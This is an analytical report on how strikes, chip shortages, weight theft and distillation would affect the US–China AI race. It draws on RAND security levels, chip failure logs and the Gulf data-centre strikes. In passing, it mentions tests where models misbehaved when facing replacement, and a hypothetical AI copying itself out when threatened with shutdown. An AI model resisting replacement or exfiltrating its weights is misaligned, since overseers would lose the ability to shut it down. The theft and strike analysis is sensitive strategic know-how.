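The AI Futures Project has applied its model to a much milder interruption, a delay in training at Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), Amodei may extend the delay if progress on safety and security is too slow.

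In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining pause would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. However, in a statement quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

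The two judgements are compatible because Amodei was considering when Anthropic's next model would appear, while Lifland was considering when AI would reach dangerous capabilities. Anthropic still has all its chips and is continuing its research, so it can find better methods during the pause and use them when the training run begins.

Lifland expects more delay from a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model for AI research. If Anthropic kept to its experimental 14-day wait throughout the transition to full automation, AI would take over all AI research about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days, applied from January 2027 to every model improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to five months.

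In this model, an attack that interrupted one large training run but left the chips working would delay the victim by days or weeks. The delays of several years come from losing the computing power for training, experiments and AI researchers together, with no quick way to replace it.

### Comparing the delay with the lead

The strike-model analysis describes a delay of one to five years as a weak result, because deterrence aims to prevent superintelligence indefinitely. But a delay that long would have a large effect on a state's position relative to its rivals. Amodei puts American models at rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the United States lost its chips, a one-year delay could erase that lead. If only China lost its chips, it could fall from several months behind to several years behind. This comparison supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument that a delay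 may be enough, although it also assumes that the victim does not pool its chips or retaliate.

The lead might change less than this suggests, because progress in one state affects progress in the other. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, one argument for slowing American companies is that it would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms and weights to steal. A strike on American clusters would also slow an attacker that relied on copying, but the strike model does not include this effect.

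A damaged state could also steal its rival's weights, immediately gaining progress that might otherwise take it years. In the equation above, *E* would jump to the rival's level while *T* stayed at a tenth. The state would match its rival briefly, then fall behind again unless it could repeat the theft. None of the simulated delays account for theft, which Wildeford and Delaney thought could keep a weaker state competitive.

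The strike model also leaves out the loss of researchers and engineers. This matters most for an attack in the near future, while people still direct the research. Later, in the AI Futures Project's model, experimental compute accounts for nearly all the research effort, so losing human staff would make little difference.

The simulation also omits how much AI work a state can do for other purposes. A state that pooled its chips could reach superintelligence almost on schedule in the simulation, even if its economy and armed forces had hardly any AI to use until then. During a war, that shortage could matter more than the date of the next AI model.

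The delays of six months to 7.5 years, the sixfold slowdown and the two-to-three-day estimate all rely on versions of the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't independently confirm one another. The model's estimate of how much research depends on experiments comes from a poll of AI researchers. Most of the uncertainty in the sixfold figure comes from uncertainty about the current rate of software progress, and the group has already had to revise its view of that rate sharply in 2026.

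## Records of lost hardware: the Gulf strikes, chip failures and wartime laboratories

In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged several of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. This is the closest real case to the simulated strikes. Chip failure logs give a rough idea of how fast a stock of installed chips would shrink without any fighting. The history of German universities in the Second World War suggests how research recovers after losing people or buildings.

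### The Gulf strikes

Iran attacked in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes a damage report from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Drones directly struck two facilities in the UAE, and a nearby drone strike damaged a facility in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and firefighting caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose Amazon because it supported the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

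AWS divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres, so that a fault in one should leave the others running. This protects against an ordinary fire or power cut, but an attacker can hit several zones. In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles also hit the Bahrain site, months after the first attack.

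Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the damaged sites were still offline in mid-September. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones and gave no date for reopening either region. By then, most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or copying whatever data they could still reach.

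A developer that had kept its only copy of a model in Bahrain would therefore have lost it for good, and a second copy in another Bahrain zone might not have helped. A copy in another country would have survived, and storing one costs very little.

But a backup is useful only if there is a computer to run it on. AWS customers could resume work because Amazon had working machines in other regions. Even so, the head of an AWS partner company told Haranas that inference capacity was already scarce. Suppose a state keeps 80% of its chips busy. If it loses 20% of its chips, the rest can still do all the work. If it loses half, the rest can do at most five eighths of it, however many backups exist.

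AWS also says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure, and Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure. During a freeze, no company could buy replacements on that scale, whatever its budget.

The two regions recovered slowly even though chips were on sale. A state that can still buy chips could make up a 90% loss in about eight months only if it had somewhere safe to install them. Amazon can expand in Louisiana while its Gulf sites stay closed, but a state under attack across its whole territory might have nowhere safe to put new machines.

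The attack also showed that drones are enough to do lasting damage to data centres, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had stressed hypersonic missiles. The UAE is now considering building data centres underground. OpenAI had been expected to take a fifth of a planned five-gigawatt complex there, but by September 2026, well over a year after the announcement, it had not signed a lease.

Both Amazon regions, opened in 2019 and 2022, were ordinary commercial cloud sites and were not known to be frontier training clusters. Their loss provides much evidence about backups and rebuilding, but little about how an AI laboratory would cope without its main cluster.

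### What has to survive besides the weights

A laboratory that wants to improve its model, and not just run it, needs more than the finished weights. The table gives rough sizes for a model with one trillion weights.

| What the laboratory needs | Approximate size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weights, at one byte each | 1 terabyte | Running the model |
| Full saved state of a training run, at 12 bytes per weight | 12 terabytes | Resuming an interrupted run |
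| 32 trillion tokens of text, at four bytes each | 128 terabytes | Training a successor from scratch |
| Decryption key | 32 bytes | Opening an encrypted copy |

The saved state is larger than the finished file because training usually stores each weight more precisely, along with two running averages used to adjust it. All of this fits on fewer than ten large hard drives. A one-gigabit connection could transfer the saved state in a little over a day and the text in about 12 days.

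The key to encrypted weights could be the easiest item to lose. If a laboratory keeps the key only on special hardware in the same data centre as the weights, a strike could destroy it and make every copy stored elsewhere useless. The copies would also be useless if only a few employees could authorise the key's use and they died or could not be reached.

Software affects how much training the surviving chips can do. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a Meta cluster of 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of AI chip Nvidia sells), something fails about every 18 minutes. With the usual method, every chip then has to stop and restart from the last saved version of the model, which takes about ten minutes. That leaves eight minutes of useful work out of every 18, or 44%.

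Meta's engineers instead split the cluster into groups of several thousand chips, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others keep training. This cuts the interruption to about three minutes and raises the share of time spent on useful training to 80%. A state that kept its chips and weights but lost this software would get a little over half as much training from the same cluster.

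The advantage would be much smaller after a severe strike. At the same failure rate, a group of 10,000 chips would have one failure about every three hours, and a ten-minute restart after each one would waste only about 6% of the time.

The system also lets restarting chips fetch the latest saved version directly from other chips in the cluster. This is fast but offers no protection if the whole cluster is destroyed, so a laboratory that feared an attack would also have to send regular copies elsewhere.

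Some repairs still depend on experienced staff. Meta traced 37 interruptions on a cluster of about 32,000 GPUs to seven servers that produced numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Finding the cause took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped to enormous values. Staff found the faulty machine by working out which server had held those weights.

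### What laboratories promise about storage

Public commitments to keep weights mostly concern old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promises to keep the weights of every model the company releases publicly or uses heavily in-house for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Claude Opus 3, withdrawn on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

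Anthropic's stated reasons for the promise are users' attachment to particular models, research on older models, the possible welfare of the models, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement. War is not among them. The commitment does not specify how many copies to keep or where, and it does not cover unfinished training runs, which would be the greatest loss if an attack came shortly before a new model was ready.

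Anthropic calls storing the weights a "small and low-cost first step", but says the cost and complexity of keeping old models publicly available rise roughly in proportion to their number. Even in peacetime, then, the company can afford to store every model but not to keep them all running.

The blog post *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* says that Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights goes beyond anything the post's author had seen from other laboratories. Other laboratories may still keep their weights without promising to. Open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 don't need such a promise, because anyone who has downloaded them has a backup.

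There is also an argument against keeping every copy. *On model weight preservation* describes a hypothetical company that discovers that its AI is dangerously capable and has to shut it down quickly. If the company keeps the weights, an outsider might steal them, or the AI might copy itself out. More copies in more places make a total loss less likely but give thieves more targets.

### How often chips fail

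The best-known record dates from 2024, when Meta published a log of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Lockwood, whose notes cover the reliability of large computers, lists 466 interruptions in 54 days, of which 419 were unplanned. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and faults in the GPUs' memory another 72. As a yearly rate, that is

(148 + 72) × (365 ÷ 54) ÷ 16,384 ≈ 9% of the chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same figure, but it counts every interruption as a dead chip, even though a reset fixes many of them.

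Newer data give a wider range of failure rates. On Meta's cluster of about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faults in the chips or their memory caused 214 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight chips, such faults occurred at a yearly rate of about 3.3% per chip. But the estimate of one failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips implies a rate of about 9% if these faults caused the same share. It is unclear, then, whether reliability has improved much since Llama 3.

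Memory has become the main weak point. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 448 Nvidia A100s and 608 newer H100s at an American research centre. Serious memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per H100 as per A100, probably because the H100 has more memory.

These chips can repair some memory faults by switching from a damaged row of memory to a spare one. If no spare row is available, the chip reports a failed repair, and staff replace chips that do this repeatedly. The H100s had eight failed repairs in 146 days, equivalent to 3.3% of the chips a year. The A100s had none in almost two and a half years. Because spare rows are limited, failed repairs could become more common as chips age, but 146 days is too short to show this.

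Much older chips can stay in service too. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, built a cluster from 128 second-hand V100s, which are two generations older than the H100, and ran language models on it for a year. But they first stress-tested the chips and rejected unsuitable ones, so the cluster is a poor guide to how many ordinary old chips would survive.

### How an installed stock would shrink

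If a share *r* of the working chips fails permanently each year and no new ones arrive, a stock that starts at N₀ shrinks to

N(t) = N₀ × (1 − r)^t

after *t* years. The table applies this to one million chips at two rates. The lower rate, 3%, is close to the figure for failed memory repairs and to the lower estimate for Meta's newer cluster. The higher one, 9%, treats every chip-related interruption in the Llama 3 log as a permanent loss.

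| Years without new chips | Working chips at 3% a year | Working chips at 9% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970,000 | 910,000 |
| 2 | 941,000 | 828,000 |
| 3 | 913,000 | 754,000 |

At the higher rate, the state would lose a quarter of its chips in three years. It would take about 24 years to lose 90%, the share that the simulated strikes destroy at once. Even the slowest published rate of algorithmic improvement, 9% a year, would almost make up for the loss in the table. Ordinary failures would therefore do far less damage than either a severe strike or the end of growth in the chip supply. If both states' chips failed at the same rate, the ratio between their chip stocks would not change.

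The table assumes that staff can keep the surviving chips in usable servers. If chips fail independently and nobody moves them between machines, only 48% of eight-chip servers would still have all their chips after three years at the lower failure rate, and 10% at the higher rate. Technicians could combine the good chips from damaged servers, but this takes skill, compatible parts and time. It would be harder if the chips were scattered across many owners and designs.

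Repairs often depend on outside companies too. *ReviveMoE* (2026), which describes ways to keep a model running after hardware breaks, cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5% of its hardware failed each month and that many cases needed repair by the vendor. If none of that hardware returned to service, 48% would be left after three years at the lower rate and 16% at the higher. These are worst cases, since most broken machines can normally be repaired. But a war that stopped chip deliveries could also stop deliveries of spare parts and visits by foreign engineers.

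*SIGMA* (2025) describes a similar dependence on outside repair in a cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced AI chips. Better automatic recovery raised the longest uninterrupted run from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 in July, but repairing broken servers still took as long as the outside service schedule required.

Spare chips help with both problems. Cui and colleagues calculate that keeping a large job available 99.9% of the time takes about 5% more chips than the job uses. Cao and colleagues kept 10% in reserve. In a freeze, those reserves would have to come from chips that could otherwise be working.

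### Retired chips and service life

The widespread claim that AI chips last only one to three years comes from an anonymous person described as a Google architect. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces the quotation to what was probably a paid interview for investors and collects evidence against the claim. Google has said some of its eight-year-old chips still run at full utilisation. In February 2026, the head of AWS said the company had never retired an A100 server, though Nvidia began making that chip in 2020.

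Goedecke also cites a study of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. It stacked its GPUs in cages and blew cold air in from below. In the bottom cage, more than 95% of the GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival was above 90% for those nearest the bottom of that cage and above 60% for those at its top. Modern AI chips draw more power, so they may not last as long. The gap between the top and bottom of the cage suggests that a state forced to use damaged or improvised cooling would lose chips faster.

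Companies often retire chips that still work. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity earns more by using it for newer chips, which do more work per watt. Once the difference in efficiency is large enough, an old chip is not worth running. During a freeze, no newer chips would arrive, so owners would have good reason to keep old chips in service and bring retired ones back.

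Old chips can run fairly large models, as the V100 cluster shows. Each V100 has only 16 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data slowly with neighbouring chips. Cao and colleagues therefore wrote software that gives each chip one or a few layers of the model and passes the results from one chip to the next. A model with 70 billion weights is divided into up to 80 stages. While a chip calculates, the server's ordinary processor fetches the data for the chip's next step, so the chip spends less time waiting.

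The 128-chip cluster would cost about $22,000 to build in 2026, compared with $600,000 for one server of eight modern B200s. But in a freeze, the number of chips matters more than their price. The study's price and output figures imply that an H100 produces roughly 200 times as many tokens per second as a V100 on the 70-billion-weight model, and about 17 times as many on a model with eight billion weights. The weights of GLM-5.3 alone would fill the memory of 44 V100s. Retired chips could therefore handle many simple jobs but could not replace a destroyed cluster, and they would use far more electricity for each answer.

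### Scientists and buildings in wartime Germany

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities, and Allied bombing later destroyed many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two events to compare the value of people and facilities in research at German and Austrian science departments.

Such a comparison is normally difficult because successful departments attract both good scientists and money for buildings. But the government dismissed people because they were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and bombers did not choose targets by the quality of a department's research. Some departments lost many scientists and others none, and the damage to buildings also varied, so Waldinger could compare how output changed across departments with different losses.

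He measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely output normally varies.

| Loss | Immediate fall in scientific output | Did the effect last? |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of human capital (scientists) | 0.2 standard deviations | Yes |
| 10% of physical capital (buildings and equipment) | 0.05 standard deviations | No |

Losing scientists did four times as much immediate damage as losing the same share of facilities, and the departments did not recover even in the long run. Losing leading scientists was especially harmful.

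For AI, this would suggest that a state should worry more about losing its researchers than its clusters. Research on a more recent war is less useful for separating the effects of the two losses. Ganguli and Waldinger found in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian scientists' output of papers fell by about 10% after the Russian invasion. About 5% of the most productive scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation, and 22% of top universities had suffered physical destruction. Cooperation with Russian scientists also collapsed, so the fall in output had several causes.

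The German comparison is a weak guide to a freeze, mainly because the universities could replace what they had lost, and the effect of the bombing faded as they did. A state cut off from new chips could repair the building around a cluster but could not replace the chips, so the immediate effect of the loss might become permanent.

Much of the science of the time also depended less on equipment than AI research does, since almost any new AI method needs chips to test it. A mathematician could continue with paper and a library. Waldinger's figures are for a loss of 10% of people or facilities. Multiplying them by nine to represent a 90% strike would assume that each further loss does the same harm as the first, but the simulations suggest that each does more.

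Scientists and equipment also stop being separate once AI does much of the research. A laboratory that relies on AI researchers would lose them along with the cluster they run on, whereas a bombed physics department still had its physicists.

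## How weights and methods reach a rival

A state that has lost its clusters, or never had enough, can still improve its position by using others' work. It can steal a rival's weights or the methods behind them, train its own model on the rival's outputs (distillation), or download published weights.

| Route | What the taker gains | Chips it still needs | In a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The rival's model as it was on the day of the theft | Enough to run it | The thief keeps the file, but newer models overtake it |
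| Stolen methods | Better ways to build every later model | Enough for experiments and training | Knowledge already taken stays useful |
| Distillation | Some of the rival's abilities, added to the taker's own model | Enough to train an existing model further, and to run it | Stops when the rival's service shuts down or blocks the taker |
| Published weights | A complete model that everyone else can also use | Enough to run it | Downloaded files remain, but new releases may stop |

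### Stolen weights

Weights are an attractive target because they contain the results of the computation, data and research that went into training. A RAND study of how to protect weights (2024) concluded that a thief who had them would need only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture (the design that determines how the weights fit together), which the thief might be able to work out from the weights. The thief's computing power also limits how much work the stolen model can do.

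RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 at leading AI companies and six in national security agencies. It then defined five security levels by the strongest attacker each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker | Typical size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
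| 3 | Criminal group, or an insider with fewer resources but better access | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth kind a year. In a freeze, a leading laboratory's weights would probably be a top priority for a hostile state, so the laboratory would need level 5. RAND claims only that a level 5 system could "plausibly" stop most top-priority operations. A billion dollars is less than 2% of what Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to cost at full size, so theft could be far cheaper than building a cluster to train a comparable model.

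Outsiders have little basis for judging which level a laboratory has reached. RAND accepts that companies cannot responsibly publish much of the relevant information. In November 2026, Amodei gave the security of weights as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next training run, which suggests he thought the company's protection needed improvement.

According to RAND, at least one leading model, and possibly two, had leaked irretrievably by 2024. RAND's examples are a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Those leaks became known because the files spread in public. A state that stole weights for its own use would want to hide the theft, so known cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

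The estimates of what attackers can do rest on expert judgement. RAND's scores are rough averages, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the possible attack methods.

### Stolen methods

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make algorithms more efficient. Some concern how a model is designed and trained, while others improve a model after pre-training or make it cheaper to run.

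A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the memories of its staff. Many insights also take very little space to write down. A 1,000-character description is about a kilobyte, a billionth the size of a file containing one trillion weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. For example, someone could have given away the central idea of the Transformer in a casual conversation.

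A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it further. A laboratory that had obtained this technique before it was published could have made all its later language models much more useful.

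The thief would still need chips, data and engineers to apply the method. A state without them could sell the method or pass it to an ally. In the earlier example, a state that had lost 90% of its chips regained its old training capacity four to nine years sooner by copying methods from an intact state. Copying would save less time if, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, the most important methods work best on large clusters.

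Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately. They also interviewed eight experts individually. The participants judged which attackers could carry out each kind of attack and how well defences would work. By comparing the two sets of answers, the researchers could see where the proposed defences were too weak or stricter than necessary.

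The resulting list has 44 kinds of attack, six of them specific to insights. The experts worried most about people, including spies, recruited insiders and employees who accidentally say too much. They thought even amateurs could carry out some attacks, because these depend mainly on mistakes inside the company.

Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, compared with eight in security engineering or security leadership. The group was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets leak than how much a rival would gain from them.

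The two lowest security levels for insights mostly require ordinary good practice, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many leading developers may already follow. Level 3 starts to slow work down. At level 4, a company restricts foreign travel and remote work and requires employees to report certain relationships. At level 5, people with access to the most sensitive insights work only at approved, isolated sites, possibly with living quarters, and each person may work in only one of the most protected areas. The last rule is especially awkward for AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

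Some of the experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted the value of advanced physical protection, while most of those from intelligence agencies thought it essential against states. Hardly anyone disputed that the strictest measures would be expensive. Secure buildings and staff vetting can also take years to set up, so a company that waited for a war to begin would probably be too late.

The ideas-production equation gives a rough sense of how much delay a leading state could accept in return for secrecy. The table uses the earlier example of two equal states, one of which loses 90% of its chips at the start of a freeze. It shows the gap in effective compute two years later, with the same illustrative values.

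| Policy of the intact state | Gap after two years |
|---|---|
| Its methods reach the damaged state freely | 10 to 1 |
| Complete secrecy that costs no research time | 24 to 1 |
| Complete secrecy that slows its research by a quarter | 18 to 1 |
| Complete secrecy that slows its research by half | 13 to 1 |

In the table, secrecy widens the lead unless it slows research to about a third of its former pace. But a state that halved its pace would have methods only 2.4 times as efficient as at the start, instead of 4.3 times, so its AI would be worse than without secrecy even though its lead would be larger. The table also assumes that nothing leaks, which the experts consider very hard to achieve.

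### Distillation

Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about large-scale distillation of American models without the owners' permission.

In a letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee dated 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, of making more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. This was the largest single campaign Anthropic had reported by then. It ran from 22 April to 5 June, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). In February, Anthropic had made similar accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, involving more than 16 million exchanges in total.

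On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and that distillation is a "critical core" of how they develop models (SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

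| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | What the outputs helped to build, according to the agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Qwen's customer service and agent functions |
| MiniMax | 13 million | The M2 model |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | V3 and R1 |
| StepFun | – | Coding and agent functions in Step 4 |
| Z.ai | – | Step-by-step reasoning |

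Training on this much material takes surprisingly few chips. If each of the 28.8 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the text used to train DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One pass through it with a model of that size would take

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (2.9 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 8.5 × 10²¹ operations.

The 10,000 H100s that could repeat V4-Pro's final training run in 16 days would finish this in about 20 minutes. About 240 H100s, roughly enough to hold the model's full training state in memory, would take 14 hours. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, as they might in long reasoning or agent tasks, the 240 chips would need six days.

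The calculation assumes that the taker already has a good pre-trained model, either its own or a published one. It also leaves out later training by trial and error, and the chips needed to serve users. The White House seems to believe that Moonshot needed chips as well as another model's answers. Quartz (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable model and of acquiring banned Nvidia servers in Thailand to build Kimi K3.

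### The replies and the strength of the evidence

China's foreign ministry called the US claims "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). ABC also reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if Washington used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

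In an earlier statement on Kimi K3, the ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, translated by CSET). Fortune (2026) reports that one American laboratory, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas the American agencies accuse the Chinese companies of breaking the terms of closed services.

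Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and added sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, also quotes researchers who criticised the lack of evidence.

Fifteen days is almost certainly too short to develop a model like K3 from scratch, but by the arithmetic above it is long enough to train an existing model on a rival's answers. Moonshot may also have had more time. Freifeld reports that Anthropic withdrew its latest Mythos and Fable models in June, so some customers must already have had access to a version of Fable. The dates don't rule out that Moonshot distilled Fable, but they don't show that it did.

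The American evidence has gaps too. Most of the models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, came out after the original V3 and R1, so their outputs could have helped only later versions. The agencies say the campaigns happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they present no direct evidence of state direction. The agencies may have secret evidence. They were also writing in support of a wider government policy against distillation.

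Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its counts are more informative than an outsider's guess. But it competes with the companies it accuses, and Reuters' *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic used the February announcement to argue for export controls on chips. Its figures measure how many answers the accounts received, but not how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

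Other American companies were less certain about Kimi K3. In July, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). The head of Arena, a company that ranks AI models, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. K3 had come first in one of Arena's coding rankings, ahead of Fable, which would be unusual for a model that had only imitated Fable.

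Published Chinese research provides evidence that does not depend on American companies. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found in this literature a deliberate effort to distil the reasoning abilities of leading models. Researchers linked to the Chinese military and defence industry did much of the work on avoiding detection. The research shows interest and technical preparation but does not establish how any particular commercial model was trained.

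The evidence as a whole makes it likely that Chinese companies have distilled American models on a large scale. It is a much weaker basis for estimating how far their models would have fallen behind without distillation.

### Published weights

Downloading a published model is the simplest route because it requires no theft. Models now often move this way from China to the United States. Fortune reports that the American startup Cursor used the Chinese model Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2, and that the delivery company DoorDash uses Kimi K2.6 for some of its simpler work.

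A state that obtains a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte each. An eight-chip H20 server, which can run GLM-5.3, has only 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the state would need at least two of them for each copy of Kimi K3.

Published weights set a minimum quality for every state's best model. After a strike, a state with a few working servers could use the best published model, even if it had lost all of its own files. But its rivals can use the same model, so published weights give it no lead over them, and chips again become the main difference between the two sides.

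### Which routes a conflict would close

Distillation depends on the rival's service because every new answer comes from the rival's chips. In peacetime, companies have commercial reasons to keep access easy. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described the resulting trade-off between preventing misuse and letting customers in. The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 26 exchanges a day, a rate that a busy legitimate customer could also reach. Legal protection is limited, since American export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation when Osmonbekov (2026) wrote about the case in June.

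On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and other countries could use them. Anthropic then disabled the models worldwide, according to Freifeld. A similar order in wartime could stop new distillation within days, though it would also cut off the company's legitimate customers.

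A state that relied on distillation would also lose access to its rival's models if it destroyed the clusters that run them. It would keep the answers it had already collected, and a laboratory could use them again to train later models. At four bytes a token, 29 billion tokens take up about 116 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The state could also collect more answers by running a stolen or published model on its own chips, but then those chips could not do other work.

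A stolen model does not depend on the leader's service, but it falls behind as the leader's models improve. The table shows how many times longer the leader's time horizon would be than the stolen model's, assuming the thief took the best model available and did not improve it.

| Time since the theft | Horizons double every 3.6 months | Horizons double every seven months | Chip supply frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
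| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 3.3 times | 1.5 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times | 11 times | 1.9 times |

The first two columns of results use METR's recent and older trends. The last column combines the frozen ideas-production equation with the slope of 0.45 that Whitfill and colleagues found, and assumes that the leader's training compute stays constant. Under these assumptions, stolen weights become outdated very slowly, because the leader can no longer enlarge its training runs and its methods improve by less each year. This column may be too favourable to the thief, since the equation did not predict the fast progress of 2026 and leaves out AI's contribution to research.

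A thief with enough chips can also train the stolen model further so that it becomes outdated more slowly. Without those chips, the thief may have to steal again, and its rival will probably have tightened security if it noticed the first theft.

A stolen model's age matters most when the two sides compete directly. The model may keep writing software or translating documents as well as before. But if its main use is to find flaws in the other side's computer systems, it becomes less useful each time that side finds and repairs those flaws with a newer model.

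According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon a better method replaces them or someone else discovers them independently. War would reduce the conferences, hiring and casual contact through which many insights spread, but spying would continue. A laboratory that had already learned a lasting method could use it in each new model, as long as it had the chips for training.

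## Chinese labs under export controls: competing with fewer chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China is the closest real example of a power competing with a much smaller installed stock of chips, and Chinese models have usually stayed less than a year behind the best American ones. But some restricted chips still reached China, and its stock kept growing.

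### China's share of the world's computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Epoch AI's world total at the end of 2025 was about 20 million, which gives China a 14% share, with a range of 9% to 24%. The 2026 strike model starts with the 14% share.

| How Chinese companies get the chips | H100-equivalents | Range |
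|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Renting in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

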